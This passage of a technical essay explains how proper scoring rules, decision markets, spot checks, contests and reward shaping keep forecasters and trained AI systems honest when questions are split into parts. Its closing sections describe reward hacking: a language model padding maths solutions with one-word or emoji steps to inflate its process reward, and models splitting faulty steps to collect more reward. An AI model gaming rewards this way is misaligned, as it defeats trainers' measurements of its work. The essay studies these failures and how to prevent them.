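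A model's list of important questions also may not show what its own forecasts depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name the points on which their forecasts would differ, then generated many forecasts of the same event and looked for the points on which they did differ. The two lists overlapped less than they did after the researchers randomly shuffled items between them. The models therefore systematically named different points from the ones that divided their forecasts, although random guesses would not necessarily have done better, since the shuffled lists contained the same items. An organiser who lets a model design a tree could get questions that have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

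### Whether splitting makes forecasts more accurate

A tree can be useful for grading even if it doesn't improve anyone's forecasts, but many people split questions in the hope of better answers. An early test is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, a 1996 paper on two experiments with graduate business students. The students answered 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by way of a related event. In the second method, they estimated the probability of the answer with and without the related event, and a formula combined these estimates:

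P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

The combined answers were more accurate, as measured by a quadratic score, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. According to the paper, this is because the formula reduces random errors and makes overly extreme answers less common. For example, if C has a known probability of one half and the two conditional estimates have independent errors of about 10 percentage points, the combined estimate has an error of about 7 points.

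This benefit comes from averaging, so it may not extend to a chain of events that must all happen. There the forecaster multiplies the probabilities, so small errors in the same direction compound. If each of ten steps has a true probability of 0.87 and the forecaster gives each one 0.80, the forecast for the whole chain is 0.11 instead of 0.25.

The evidence for language models is mixed. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts, including one that told the model to break down its forecast. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* that this line of work has shown only limited gains from prompting alone.

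In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) went beyond changing the prompt by having an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions and GPT-5 research and answer them. Gemini 3 Pro then used the subquestions and answers to make the final forecast. Its average Brier score fell from 0.141 without the subquestions to 0.132 with them, and the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4 percent of random resamples of the data.

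The splitting itself may not have caused the improvement. The subquestions brought additional research, most of it two days newer than the research on the main questions, and the experiment didn't test the model with the same effort spent on the undivided question. The forecasts became better calibrated, meaning their probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely, but slightly worse at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

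Cao and colleagues split the evidence instead of the future events. In their system, AuditForecast, a language model calculates a starting probability from a quantitative model, such as one based on a stock's past volatility. The language model then lists other relevant facts and gives each a number by which to multiply the odds (the probability that the event will happen divided by the probability that it won't). When GPT-5.4 searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose, its average Brier score was 0.134 on Polymarket questions and 0.103 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. AuditForecast with the same model reduced these scores to 0.123 and 0.087.

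Multiplying the odds is correct only if the facts are independent given the outcome. Suppose the starting probability is 20 percent, or odds of 0.25, and two news reports would each double the odds. Multiplying by both raises the probability to 50 percent. But if both reports describe the same development, the odds should double only once, which gives 33 percent. AuditForecast merges or discards overlapping facts. Without this step, its Brier score worsened from 0.076 to 0.082, though the test covered only 37 events.

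*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving models extra rewards during training for good forecasts on subquestions. For a presidential election, a subquestion might be whether two candidates will form an alliance. The paper suggests that trainers could write some subquestions in hindsight, about events that influenced the result. This would undermine a proper score, because the choice of question would reveal the answer. If trainers ask about an alliance only when one was formed, the model gets the most reward by always predicting an alliance, however unlikely it seemed beforehand.

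## Which pieces get checked, and where effort goes

Forecasters, like trainers, can influence which subquestions get asked if their answer to one question affects which question comes next. An examiner may ask a follow-up only when the first answer sounds promising, and the organiser of a question tree may drop a branch that forecasters call unlikely. In a debate, the debaters' statements determine which subclaim the judge examines. In these cases, adding up proper scores no longer guarantees honesty.

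### When an answer decides the next question

Suppose an overseer uses the log score and asks a second question only if the answer to the first is at least 0.50. Judy's probability is 0.50 on both. If she reports 0.50 each time, her expected loss is 0.693 per question, or 1.386 in total. If she says 0.49 on the first question, her expected loss on it rises by only 0.0002 and the overseer doesn't ask the second, so her total is about 0.693. Even if her probability on the first question were 0.99, she would do better by saying 0.49, with an expected total loss of 0.713 instead of 0.749.

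Unlike a forecaster on a fixed tree, Judy can affect whether a question comes up, and every extra question adds to her expected loss.

The overseer might try to make up for this by adding a bonus of 1 for each question answered. Judy then expects to gain 0.307 from the second question, so she has no reason to avoid it. But the bonus gives other people a reason to exaggerate to reach that question. Someone who believes 0.50 on the second question would report 0.50 on both if their belief on the first were 0.20, or anywhere between about 0.13 and 0.50.

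A bonus of 0.693 would leave Judy indifferent to the second question. But someone who is 90 percent sure of the second answer expects to lose only 0.325 on it, so they would still exaggerate to get the bonus. The right bonus depends on how uncertain each person is about the second question, which the overseer doesn't know. An overseer who pays 1 minus the Brier score has the same problem, because that formula includes a bonus of 1 per question.

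*Scoring Rules for Adaptive Multi-stage Questions* (Ling and Manek, 2017) calculates how much a respondent gains by misreporting, measured as the best size of the lie, under a quadratic score. In its example, a respondent first says how likely each of two stock exchanges is to do better next week. The overseer then draws one of two follow-up questions at random, with the probabilities the respondent gave. If the respondent is certain of the answer to one follow-up and has no idea about the other, the best strategy is to add 12.5 percentage points to the probability of being asked the easy one.

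The overseer can avoid the problem by choosing all the questions in advance, or by asking everyone the follow-up. If that takes too long, she can make the follow-up random and divide its score by the chance of asking it. Suppose she asks the follow-up 90 percent of the time after an answer of at least 0.50, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. When the overseer asks it, Judy expects to lose 0.693/0.9 in the first case and 0.693/0.1 in the second. Either way, the follow-up adds 0.693 to Judy's expected total loss, so she has nothing to gain by changing her first answer.

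Ling and Manek also consider giving the first question much more weight than the follow-up, which limits the lie but doesn't remove it. By their formula, a weight of 10 is enough to keep the error in their example within 5 percentage points, though they give the weight as 100. With a sharp threshold like the one Judy faces, people whose belief is between 0.50 and about 0.56 still have a reason to answer just under 0.50, even at a weight of 100. The weights also multiply when follow-ups have their own follow-ups, so the payments for the earliest questions soon become enormous.

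Their exact solution multiplies the two scores instead of adding them. It pays a reward, and it assumes that the results of the two questions are independent. Write p for the respondent's true probability for an option, q for the stated one, and m for 1 plus the expected reward on the follow-up to which that option leads. If the overseer draws the follow-up with the stated probabilities, then

expected reward = sum over the options of m × [p² − (p − q)²]

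Each bracket is largest when q equals p, and m is always positive, so an attractive follow-up makes honesty about its option more valuable. Oddly, a respondent who has stated more than twice an option's true probability does best by answering its follow-up as badly as possible.

### Forecasts about options nobody takes

Sometimes the overseer herself decides whether a condition comes true. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers, A and B, is more likely to finish a project on time. She sets up a *decision market*, an idea of Robin Hanson's, in which experts forecast the result of each option before she picks one. Each expert earns the amount by which their forecast improves the score of the market's current forecast. The manager cancels all forecasts about the developer she doesn't hire, because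 nobody will learn how that developer would have done.

The market gives A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 percent chance. One expert thinks the right figures are 70 and 80. If she is honest, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, since the market was already right about B. If she pretends that B's chance is 65 percent, the manager hires A and never finds out that the forecast for B was false, and she gets paid for correcting the forecast for A.

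Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010 and proved that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy for every expert in such a market.

A single expert whose score doesn't depend on an earlier forecast may prefer the option that is easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one option succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. An honest expert leads the decision maker to the better option and expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the expert instead says the better option has only a 20 percent chance, the decision maker takes the worse one, and the expert's expected score improves to 0.19. The expert's record still looks perfect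 because the forecast for the option taken is correct.

Chen and colleagues solve the problem in the same way as for follow-up questions. The decision maker gives every option some chance and divides each score by the chance of the option she takes. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent of the time. Under the log score, the expert's expected rewards are:

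| Method | Honest about B (80%) | Lies about B (65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire the favourite and cancel the other forecast | 0 | 0.022 |
| Hire at random (95% or 5%) and divide by the chance | 0.022 | −0.033 |

The division makes the expert's expected reward equal the sum of what she would earn on each developer separately, whichever developer is the favourite. Her lie about B now loses her more reward than she can gain on A.

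Chen and colleagues also prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen. If the manager will certainly not hire B, two experts who disagree only about B both expect the same reward from any given report, so no payment can give each of them a strict reason to state her own view.

Choosing at random occasionally leads to a bad decision and some very large payments. If B gets the job on the 5 percent chance and finishes on time, the expert who lied loses 4.15, twenty times the ordinary penalty. The most the decision maker might have to pay grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. If she has a budget of 20 and the payment on any option could reach 1 before it is divided by that option's chance, every option needs a chance of at least 5 percent. With two options she can take the favourite 95 percent of the time, but with ten options only 55 percent, and with more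 than twenty she can't run the market at all. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that passes this risk to a third party.

Experts also have to believe that the manager will hire the weaker candidate if the draw selects them. Chen and colleagues call such a choice "simply not credible behavior". *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the draw by scoring forecasts of a proxy that people can observe whichever option the decision maker takes. For example, the manager could give both developers a short test and have experts forecast the results. She could then always hire the favourite, although the forecasts would be only as useful as the test.

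None of this helps if an expert cares who gets the job. Chen and colleagues assume she doesn't, whereas *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision and might distort their forecasts to influence it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Boeken and colleagues study forecasts that influence the events they describe. In one of their examples, policymakers impose social distancing if forecasters say that a surge in Covid-19 cases is more likely than not, and the distancing prevents the surge. If forecasters say a surge is unlikely, policymakers do nothing and the surge comes, so no single probability can be correct.

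Splitting the question solves this part of the problem. A forecaster can say that a surge is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements are true whatever policymakers do. This works if the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision about distancing. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the conditional forecasts can also be self-defeating.

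But a correct forecast may still not be the one that scores best. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can fail even when every option has some chance of being chosen, unless something is known about how the decision responds to the forecast. An honest forecast might make people more likely to choose an option that is hard to predict, while a false one might steer them to an easier option. Giving every option a chance is therefore not enough unless the overseer also divides the score by that chance, which they may not know when other people make the decision.

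They offer two other remedies. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a small proper score for the forecast about the option taken. In the example with success rates of 50 and 25 percent, suppose a success pays 1 and the overseer adds 0.2 times (1 minus the Brier score). An honest forecaster earns 0.65 on average, while one who steers the decision maker to the worse option earns 0.41. The added score must not outweigh the difference between the options, so the overseer has to know roughly how large that difference is.

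The other remedy removes the advantage of predictable options. The expected Brier score is the forecaster's squared error plus a part that comes from the event's own uncertainty, and only the second part makes one option easier than another. If the same forecast applies to several cases, the overseer can estimate the first part alone. When a fraction r of n cases succeed after a forecast of f, the estimate is

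(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

With a forecast of 0.50 and six successes in ten cases, this is 0.01 − 0.027, or about −0.017. A squared error can't be negative, but the estimate is right on average. An expert who talks down the better option then gains nothing by it, but she also loses nothing, because the overseer still has no cases to test her claims about the option nobody took.

Boeken and colleagues also mention 2025 work by Hudson in which several forecasters compete and one's gain is another's loss.

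### Checking one piece in ten

An overseer who has ten subanswers and time to check only one faces a similar problem, except that she can easily choose at random. She waits until all the subanswers are in, draws one, and multiplies its loss by ten. Each subanswer has a one in ten chance of counting ten times, so the expected result is the sum of all ten losses. If the score on each subanswer is proper, answering honestly is still the best strategy for every one.

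The pieces don't all need the same chance of being checked. The overseer can check suspicious answers half the time and ordinary ones one time in twenty, then multiply the loss by 2 for a suspicious answer and by 20 for an ordinary one. The answerer gains nothing on average by making a weak answer look ordinary, because the larger multiplier offsets the lower chance of a check. This fails if some pieces can never be checked, or if the answerer can find out beforehand which ones the overseer will check.

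Multiplying by ten works because the log score for the whole question is the sum of the scores on its pieces. It doesn't work for estimating the probability of the whole answer, which is a product. Suppose the answerer gave the truth a probability of 1 on nine pieces and 0.50 on the tenth, so that she gave the whole answer 0.50, a log loss of 0.693. Checking one piece at random, the overseer estimates the loss as 0 nine times in ten and 6.93 one time in ten, which averages 0.693, the true loss. If the overseer converts each estimate back into a probability, she gets 1 nine times in ten and 0.001 one time in ten, which averages 0.90 rather than 0.50.

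The same difficulty arises when each step is simply right or wrong and the whole answer is right only if every step is. Suppose there are two steps and the overseer checks one at random. Whatever formula she uses, the average grade is a number that depends only on step one plus a number that depends only on step two. The grades for "both right" and "both wrong" therefore add up to the same total as the grades for "only step one right" and "only step two right". But the whole answer should get 1 if both steps are right and 0 otherwise, so the first total should be 1 and the second 0, which no formula can achieve.

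A correction exists if the overseer decides independently whether to check each step, so that she occasionally checks them all. If each step has a one in ten chance of being checked, she starts from a grade of 1 and multiplies it by −9 for every error she finds. An answer with one error gets 1 nine times in ten and −9 once, which averages to the correct grade of 0. An answer with two errors gets 81 if she finds both. The average is still correct, but few overseers would want to give such a high reward to an answer with two errors.

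Even for a sum, a single spot check gives a very noisy estimate of the loss on one answer. In the example with a true loss of 0.693, the estimate has a standard deviation of 2.08, so the overseer would need to average over about 430 such answers to bring the standard error down to 0.1. This noise matters less when training an AI system on many thousands of answers than when deciding which of two people to hire.

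Large multipliers also push the answers of people who dislike risk further from their beliefs. Suppose an answerer's displeasure grows as the exponential of her total Brier loss, so each unit of loss bothers her more than the last. If she believes an event has a 90 percent chance and the overseer checks everything, her best answer is about 0.82. If the overseer checks one piece in ten and multiplies its loss by ten, her best answer is about 0.59.

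Overseers often can't impose such large penalties. Capping the multiplied loss at a limit would make the rule improper, as it does with the log score. Lowering the multiplier until no loss exceeds the limit is better, because the honest answer remains the best one.

However, a lower multiplier weakens the incentive to work. Suppose the effort of thinking about a piece is as bad for the answerer as raising her Brier score by 0.05, and thinking improves her expected score from 0.25 to 0.10. She does the work if every piece is checked, because she gains 0.15, but not if only one in ten is checked and there is no multiplier, because her expected gain is then 0.015. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) likewise note in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that with bounded scores, the incentive for effort falls in proportion to the rate of checking.

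### Effort moves to what is measured

Proper scores give people a reason to state what they believe, but the quality of those beliefs depends on how people spend their time. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to an imperfect measure of the results on each task, though some tasks may have no usable measure.

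In the simplest version of the model, the worker finds an hour of effort equally burdensome on every task, so they put all their effort into the task with the highest bonus per hour. A researcher with ten hours for two subquestions, only one of which the overseer grades, will spend all ten on that one. If the value of the whole answer is the product of the hours spent on each part, the answer is worth zero, compared with 25 for an even split. Raising the bonus on the graded subquestion makes the problem worse.

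Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, the best bonus for the other tasks may be small or zero. For example, they said teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. The argument for a flat wage assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it among the tasks as the employer asks.

This gives an overseer with limited time a reason to draw pieces at random instead of always checking the easy ones. If every piece takes the same work, has the same chance of being checked and carries the same multiplier, moving an hour from one piece to another brings no advantage. Random checks can't help with pieces the overseer doesn't know how to grade.

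### When adding up scores wastes the reward

If the total reward is capped, an overseer who adds up separate scores has to divide the cap among the pieces, and each piece may be worth too little to justify the work. Li, Hartline and colleagues encountered this problem in peer grading, where students mark each other's homework and the teacher compares their marks with her own. A student can either read the homework or guess from the class average.

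Suppose there are ten criteria, the student starts at 50 percent on each, and reading the homework has a one in ten chance of revealing the truth about each criterion. An answer of 50 percent earns a reward of 0.5, and a certain, correct answer earns 1. If the teacher averages the ten rewards, each discovery raises the average by 0.05. The student expects to make one discovery, so reading raises the expected average by 0.05.

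The teacher could instead score only the criterion on which the student expects to do best. One discovery is then enough to raise the reward from 0.5 to 1. The chance of at least one discovery is 65 percent, so reading raises the expected reward by 0.33. With a hundred criteria and a one in a hundred chance of a discovery on each, reading raises the expected reward by 0.005 if the teacher averages the scores and by 0.32 if the teacher scores only the best criterion.

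Li, Hartline and colleagues prove that adding separate scores can weaken the incentive by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of criteria. Scoring only the student's best criterion always gives at least an eighth of the strongest possible incentive, and the teacher needs to know only the average mark on each criterion. When mistakes are rare, this method mainly rewards students for spotting them. It doesn't reward students for taking care on the other criteria, though a small additional score could give them a reason to be honest about those.

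Checking one homework at random doesn't avoid the problem. Li, Hartline and colleagues point out that if a student marks several homeworks and the teacher grades her on one picked at random, her incentives are the same as if the teacher averaged her scores on all of them. They leave open whether another rule could combine strong incentives with few checks.

In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022), a student chooses which of several separate tasks to work on, each requiring its own effort. Reading a homework is different, because one reading may reveal several things at once. The paper compares two scoring rules with a maximum reward of 1. One adds up separate scores, shifts the total and cuts it off at 0 and 1. The other, a threshold rule, gives the full reward for a certain number of right answers and nothing if any answer is wrong. Under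 the threshold rule, a student who knows too few answers gets the reward she could expect from guessing the rest.

Whether separate scores or a threshold works better depends on how often effort succeeds. Suppose each task takes 0.02 in effort and reveals its answer only one time in twenty. A separate score has to range up to 0.8 to make a task worth doing, so the teacher can reward only one. With a threshold of one right answer, the student will work on five. Now suppose each task takes 0.01 in effort and reveals its answer half the time. A separate score then needs to reach only 0.04, so the teacher can reward 25 tasks. With a threshold of one right answer, the student would still work on only five, because they will probably have found an answer by then.

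Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of the two methods always achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible rule's value. This guarantee is very weak for any one class, but it holds for any number of tasks. Finding the best rule exactly is computationally intractable in general. They also warn that cutting off a sum of proper scores can make the total improper, so the teacher must choose the shift and the separate scores carefully.

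### Prizes for the best score

Many organisers give a prize to whoever has the best total instead of paying forecasters their scores, which changes the incentive even if every score is proper. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two people, one who believes an event has an 80 percent chance and one who believes it has a 90 percent chance. If both are honest, the one who said 80 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. Saying 95 instead would raise her chance of winning to 80 percent by her own estimate, because she would then win whenever the event happens.

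The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data science site Kaggle, openly used this kind of strategy. He built one model of the games and another of "what the competitors are likely to submit", then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Splitting the question doesn't reduce a contestant's reason to exaggerate. Under the log score, a coherent forecaster's scores on the pieces add up to their score on the whole question, so the same person wins either way. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some false statements must do just as well as the truth.

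Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning the prize. With two forecasters and a reward of 1 minus the Brier score, each person's chance is one half plus half the difference between her reward and her rival's. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80 percent expects a 50.5 percent chance of winning if she says 80 and a 49.4 percent chance if she says 95. The lottery also works for people who dislike risk, since anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it.

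A forecaster who is right when a rival is off by ten points has only a 50.5 percent chance of winning the prize. Witkowski and colleagues show that, for two forecasters and one event, no other contest that keeps people honest is better at picking the more accurate one, under mild conditions. With many events, they hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches certainty, but slowly. If the two forecasters differed in the same way on every event and the one who said 80 was right, she would need about 27,000 events for a 95 percent chance of the prize. If everyone could be trusted to answer honestly, comparing total Brier scores would take about 170 events.

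The version with many lotteries also assumes that learning about one event doesn't change anyone's forecast for another. That assumption usually fails for the pieces of a larger question, such as the two votes on the bill. For related events, Witkowski and colleagues instead extend the single lottery, which keeps forecasters honest but gives the best of them a smaller advantage.

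## Paying for each change in an estimate

An organiser who wants one good estimate can let everyone revise the same number and pay each person for improving it. The decision market for hiring a developer worked this way. Robin Hanson invented the method and calls it a *market scoring rule*. Each payment is the difference between two successive scores, so the total is easy to work out. People who train AI systems use the same arithmetic to reward individual steps of reasoning.

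### Hanson's market scoring rule

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) sets out the rule. The organiser publishes a starting estimate, and anyone may replace the current estimate with a new one. When the outcome arrives, each participant receives the loss on the estimate they replaced minus the loss on their own, so anyone who made the estimate worse has to pay the difference.

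Suppose the organiser's initial estimate of the chance that the bill passes both chambers is 0.30. Karen raises it to 0.40, and Liam then raises it to 0.60.

| Score and outcome | Karen's payment | Liam's payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, bill passes | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| Log, bill fails | −0.154 | −0.405 | −0.560 |
| Brier, bill passes | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Brier, bill fails | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.27 |

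Each total is what one person would have earned by moving the estimate straight from 0.30 to 0.60. The loss on 0.40 counts against Karen and in favour of Liam, so it cancels. A sum of successive differences in which only the first and last terms survive is a *telescoping sum*. With L₀ for the loss on the starting estimate and L₁, L₂ and L₃ for the losses on the next three,

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + (L₂ − L₃) = L₀ − L₃

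The cancellation only requires subtraction, so it works for every scoring rule. If the rule is also proper, a participant who makes one change does best by reporting what they believe. Karen can't affect the loss on 0.30, so she maximises her expected payment by minimising the expected loss on her own estimate. If she believes the probability is 0.40 and reports it, she expects to earn 0.023 under the log score, which is the divergence of 0.40 from 0.30. If she agrees with the current estimate, she can leave it alone and earn nothing.

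Telescoping also limits what the organiser pays, however many people take part. With the log score and a start of 0.30, the organiser can lose at most 1.204, which happens if the bill passes and the last participant was certain it would. If 0.30 was the right starting probability, the expected cost is at most 0.611, the entropy of the question. Participants also don't need to find someone to bet against. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, points out that the rule works like an ordinary scoring rule when few people trade and like an automated market maker when many do.

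The argument for honesty assumes that participants don't return to change the estimate again. Suppose the estimate is 0.50 and Mona believes 0.80. If she reports 0.80 and nobody changes the estimate afterward, she expects to earn 0.193 under the log score. If she reports 0.20 instead, and Noah takes this as evidence and lowers the estimate to 0.10, she can then raise it to 0.80. She expects her two moves together to earn 0.724 and Noah's move to lose 0.531. Their combined score is still 0.193, but Mona has profited from misleading Noah. Hanson acknowledges that people may be tempted to "strategically lie" along the way, though in theory repeated reports should eventually bring everyone to a common estimate.

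Telescoping applies to successive estimates of one question, and doesn't make the scores on different subquestions add up. If an organiser runs a separate market on each of the two votes, then under the log score the payments add up to those from a single market on the bill's three endings. Under the Brier score they generally don't.

### Bets on one part of a question

The choice of scoring rule also matters inside a single market on several connected events. People who know about one connection between events should be able to correct the estimate of it without changing estimates they know nothing about. Hanson proves two theorems about this. He uses B for the condition and A for the event that may depend on it, the reverse of the letters used earlier for the bill.

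The first theorem is that under the log rule, a bet on A given B leaves P(B) unchanged. In Hanson's example, someone who bets that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday doesn't change the estimated chance of rain on Monday. Under the log score, a trader's payment for an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This bet is cancelled if Monday is dry, so the payment for every outcome with a dry Monday must be zero. The logarithm of a ratio is zero only if the ratio is 1, so the probabilities of those outcomes don't change, and neither does the chance of rain on Monday.

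The bet also doesn't change the estimated chance of rain on Wednesday given rain on both Monday and Tuesday. Every outcome with rain on both days brings the trader the same payment, so the probabilities of those outcomes all change by the same factor. If Wednesday's weather was independent of Monday's in the market's estimates once Tuesday's weather was known, it still is after the bet.

By the second theorem, the log rule is the only one that leaves P(B) unchanged after every such bet when there are three or more outcomes. Under the quadratic (Brier) rule, some of these bets change P(B) even with only three outcomes. Suppose the market's probabilities are 0.5 for rain on both days, 0.1 for rain on Monday only and 0.4 for a dry Monday. A trader makes a small bet that it will rain on Tuesday, given that it rains on Monday.

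| Outcome | Old probability | New probability | Trader's Brier payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on both days (A and B) | 0.500 | 0.507 | +0.006 |
| Rain on Monday only (B without A) | 0.100 | 0.089 | −0.030 |
| Dry Monday (not B) | 0.400 | 0.404 | 0 |

The trader took no risk on Monday's weather, but the chance of rain on Monday fell from 0.600 to 0.596. It fell because the Brier score for a dry Monday includes the squares of all three probabilities. Moving probability from the outcome at 0.1 to the outcome at 0.5 raises the sum of the squares, so the probability of a dry Monday must rise to keep the payment for a dry Monday at zero. The trader could hold the chance of rain on Monday at 0.600, but would then lose about 0.009 if Monday was dry. If the first two probabilities had been equal, a very small bet would have left the chance of rain on Monday unchanged.

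Hanson proves the second theorem with differential equations for the market's prices, but the theorem is closely related to the results about local scores. If every bet between two outcomes leaves the probability of a third unchanged, then moving probability between those two can't change the payment for the third, so each payment must depend only on the probability of its own outcome. With at least three outcomes, the log score is the only proper rule with this property.

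The log rule also lets an organiser ask about combinations of events without raising the maximum expected cost, because the entropy of a set of events is never more than the sum of their separate entropies. For example, an organiser who pays for estimates of rain on each of three days can get estimates for all eight combinations of rainy and dry days at no greater maximum expected cost. The main obstacle is the calculation. Hanson notes that updating the probabilities can become intractable when many events are connected.

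*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes two markets, DAGGRE and SciCast, built to handle this with a network showing which events depend on which. DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions on foreign affairs open at a time and 300 users a month. The team planned for SciCast, a market on science and technology, to have about ten times as many questions and users. DAGGRE paid its users, but not for performance, so its record is weak evidence of how people behave when their income depends on the score.

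### Shaping rewards during training

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. If the only reward comes at the end, as with a mark for the final answer to a long calculation, it is hard to tell which steps helped. Trainers can add smaller rewards along the way, called *reward shaping*, but these may change which behaviour gets the most reward. In an experiment from the 1990s, a system learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

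In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The trainer gives each state a number called its *potential*, written Φ. The potential could be the estimated chance of success from that state. Each action then earns an extra reward of

γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which training multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 1 there is no discount, and the extra rewards telescope in the same way as Hanson's payments. Riding away from the goal costs exactly as much as riding back earns.

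Suppose a system solving a maths problem starts with an estimated 0.30 chance of success, and its three steps change this to 0.50, then 0.45, then 0.80. The steps score 0.20, −0.05 and 0.35. When the system finishes, the potential drops to zero, which subtracts 0.80, and a correct answer adds 1. The total is 0.70, which is the 1 for the correct answer minus the initial 0.30. A wrong answer would have made the total −0.30. The steps affect the total only if they affect the answer.

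*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives two conditions for this. The shaping must use the same discount factor as the other rewards, and the potential must be zero after the last step. The extra rewards still to come then add up to −Φ(current state), whatever the system does next. This lowers the value of every available action by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

The condition about the last step is easy to overlook. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of the reasoning so far as the potential. It sets this score to zero for the bare question but doesn't return it to zero at the end, so the extra rewards add up to the score of the finished response. The trainer therefore doesn't have to score the intermediate steps. But this total varies between responses, so adding it can change which response gets the highest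 reward.

Errors in the middle estimates are less serious. If the true chance after the first step is 0.40 and the trainer puts it at 0.50, the first step's score is 0.10 too high and the second's is 0.10 too low. The total is still right, but the model may learn the wrong lesson about each step until the errors average out.

According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had a related result in 1975, and Ng and colleagues added the partial converse that no other additive form preserves the best behaviour in every possible environment. Other forms may preserve it in an environment whose rules are known. Wiewiora (2011, a note that first appeared in 2003) proves that, for some common learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as initial estimates of value. A good potential can therefore speed up learning, and a bad one can slow it down, without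 changing the best behaviour.

### Bonuses for correct steps

Much of the work on AI reasoning instead started with whether each step is correct. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues used maths word problems to compare feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of model-written solutions, and released the labels as the dataset PRM800K. Developers can use such labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a new solution, whereas an *outcome reward model* scores only the whole solution.

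A fixed bonus for every correct step rewards padding. Suppose a correct step earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1. A solution with four correct steps and the right answer earns 1.4, while one with twenty true but useless steps and a wrong answer earns 2. Under potential-based shaping, a useless step earns nothing because it doesn't change the chance of success.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes repeated bonuses, which can favour long attempts and delay the finish, from a bonus given once for reaching a milestone. The one-time bonus can't accumulate, but it can still make the system choose a route that passes the milestone over a better one that doesn't.

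Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed padding in practice. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems, rewarding correct answers and, in some runs, adding a process reward model's score for every step. The model learned to add steps of a single word or an emoji. One such solution received a total reward of 146. The process reward model's training labels may have contributed. A step was labelled correct if any of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer, and an empty step after good work easily meets that standard.

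| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 |
| Plus step scores, added up | 11.16 |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30 |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.44 |

*Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so steps that score above the threshold get no reward and steps below it get a negative one. *Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When these rewards are added up, every score but the first cancels, so padding later in the solution doesn't raise the total. The first score still depends on what the model writes, so Delta lacks the full guarantee of potential-based shaping. Delta also subtracts in the opposite direction from potential-based shaping, so a step followed by a better one gets a negative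 reward.

Both changes prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added less than one point to what rewarding correct answers achieved alone. Gao and colleagues tested artificially padded solutions and found that length penalties and averaging over length could still favour padding.

A system can also increase its reward by changing where one step ends and the next begins. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) studies a reward for the part of a solution before the first error. Models responded by breaking a large faulty step into many short ones, so that more of the text fell before the error and was rewarded. Leaving the last portion of the correct part unrewarded greatly reduced the number of steps. A telescoping reward avoids this problem, because raising the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.70 earns a total of 0.30 whether it takes one step or ten.

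### Rewards for progress

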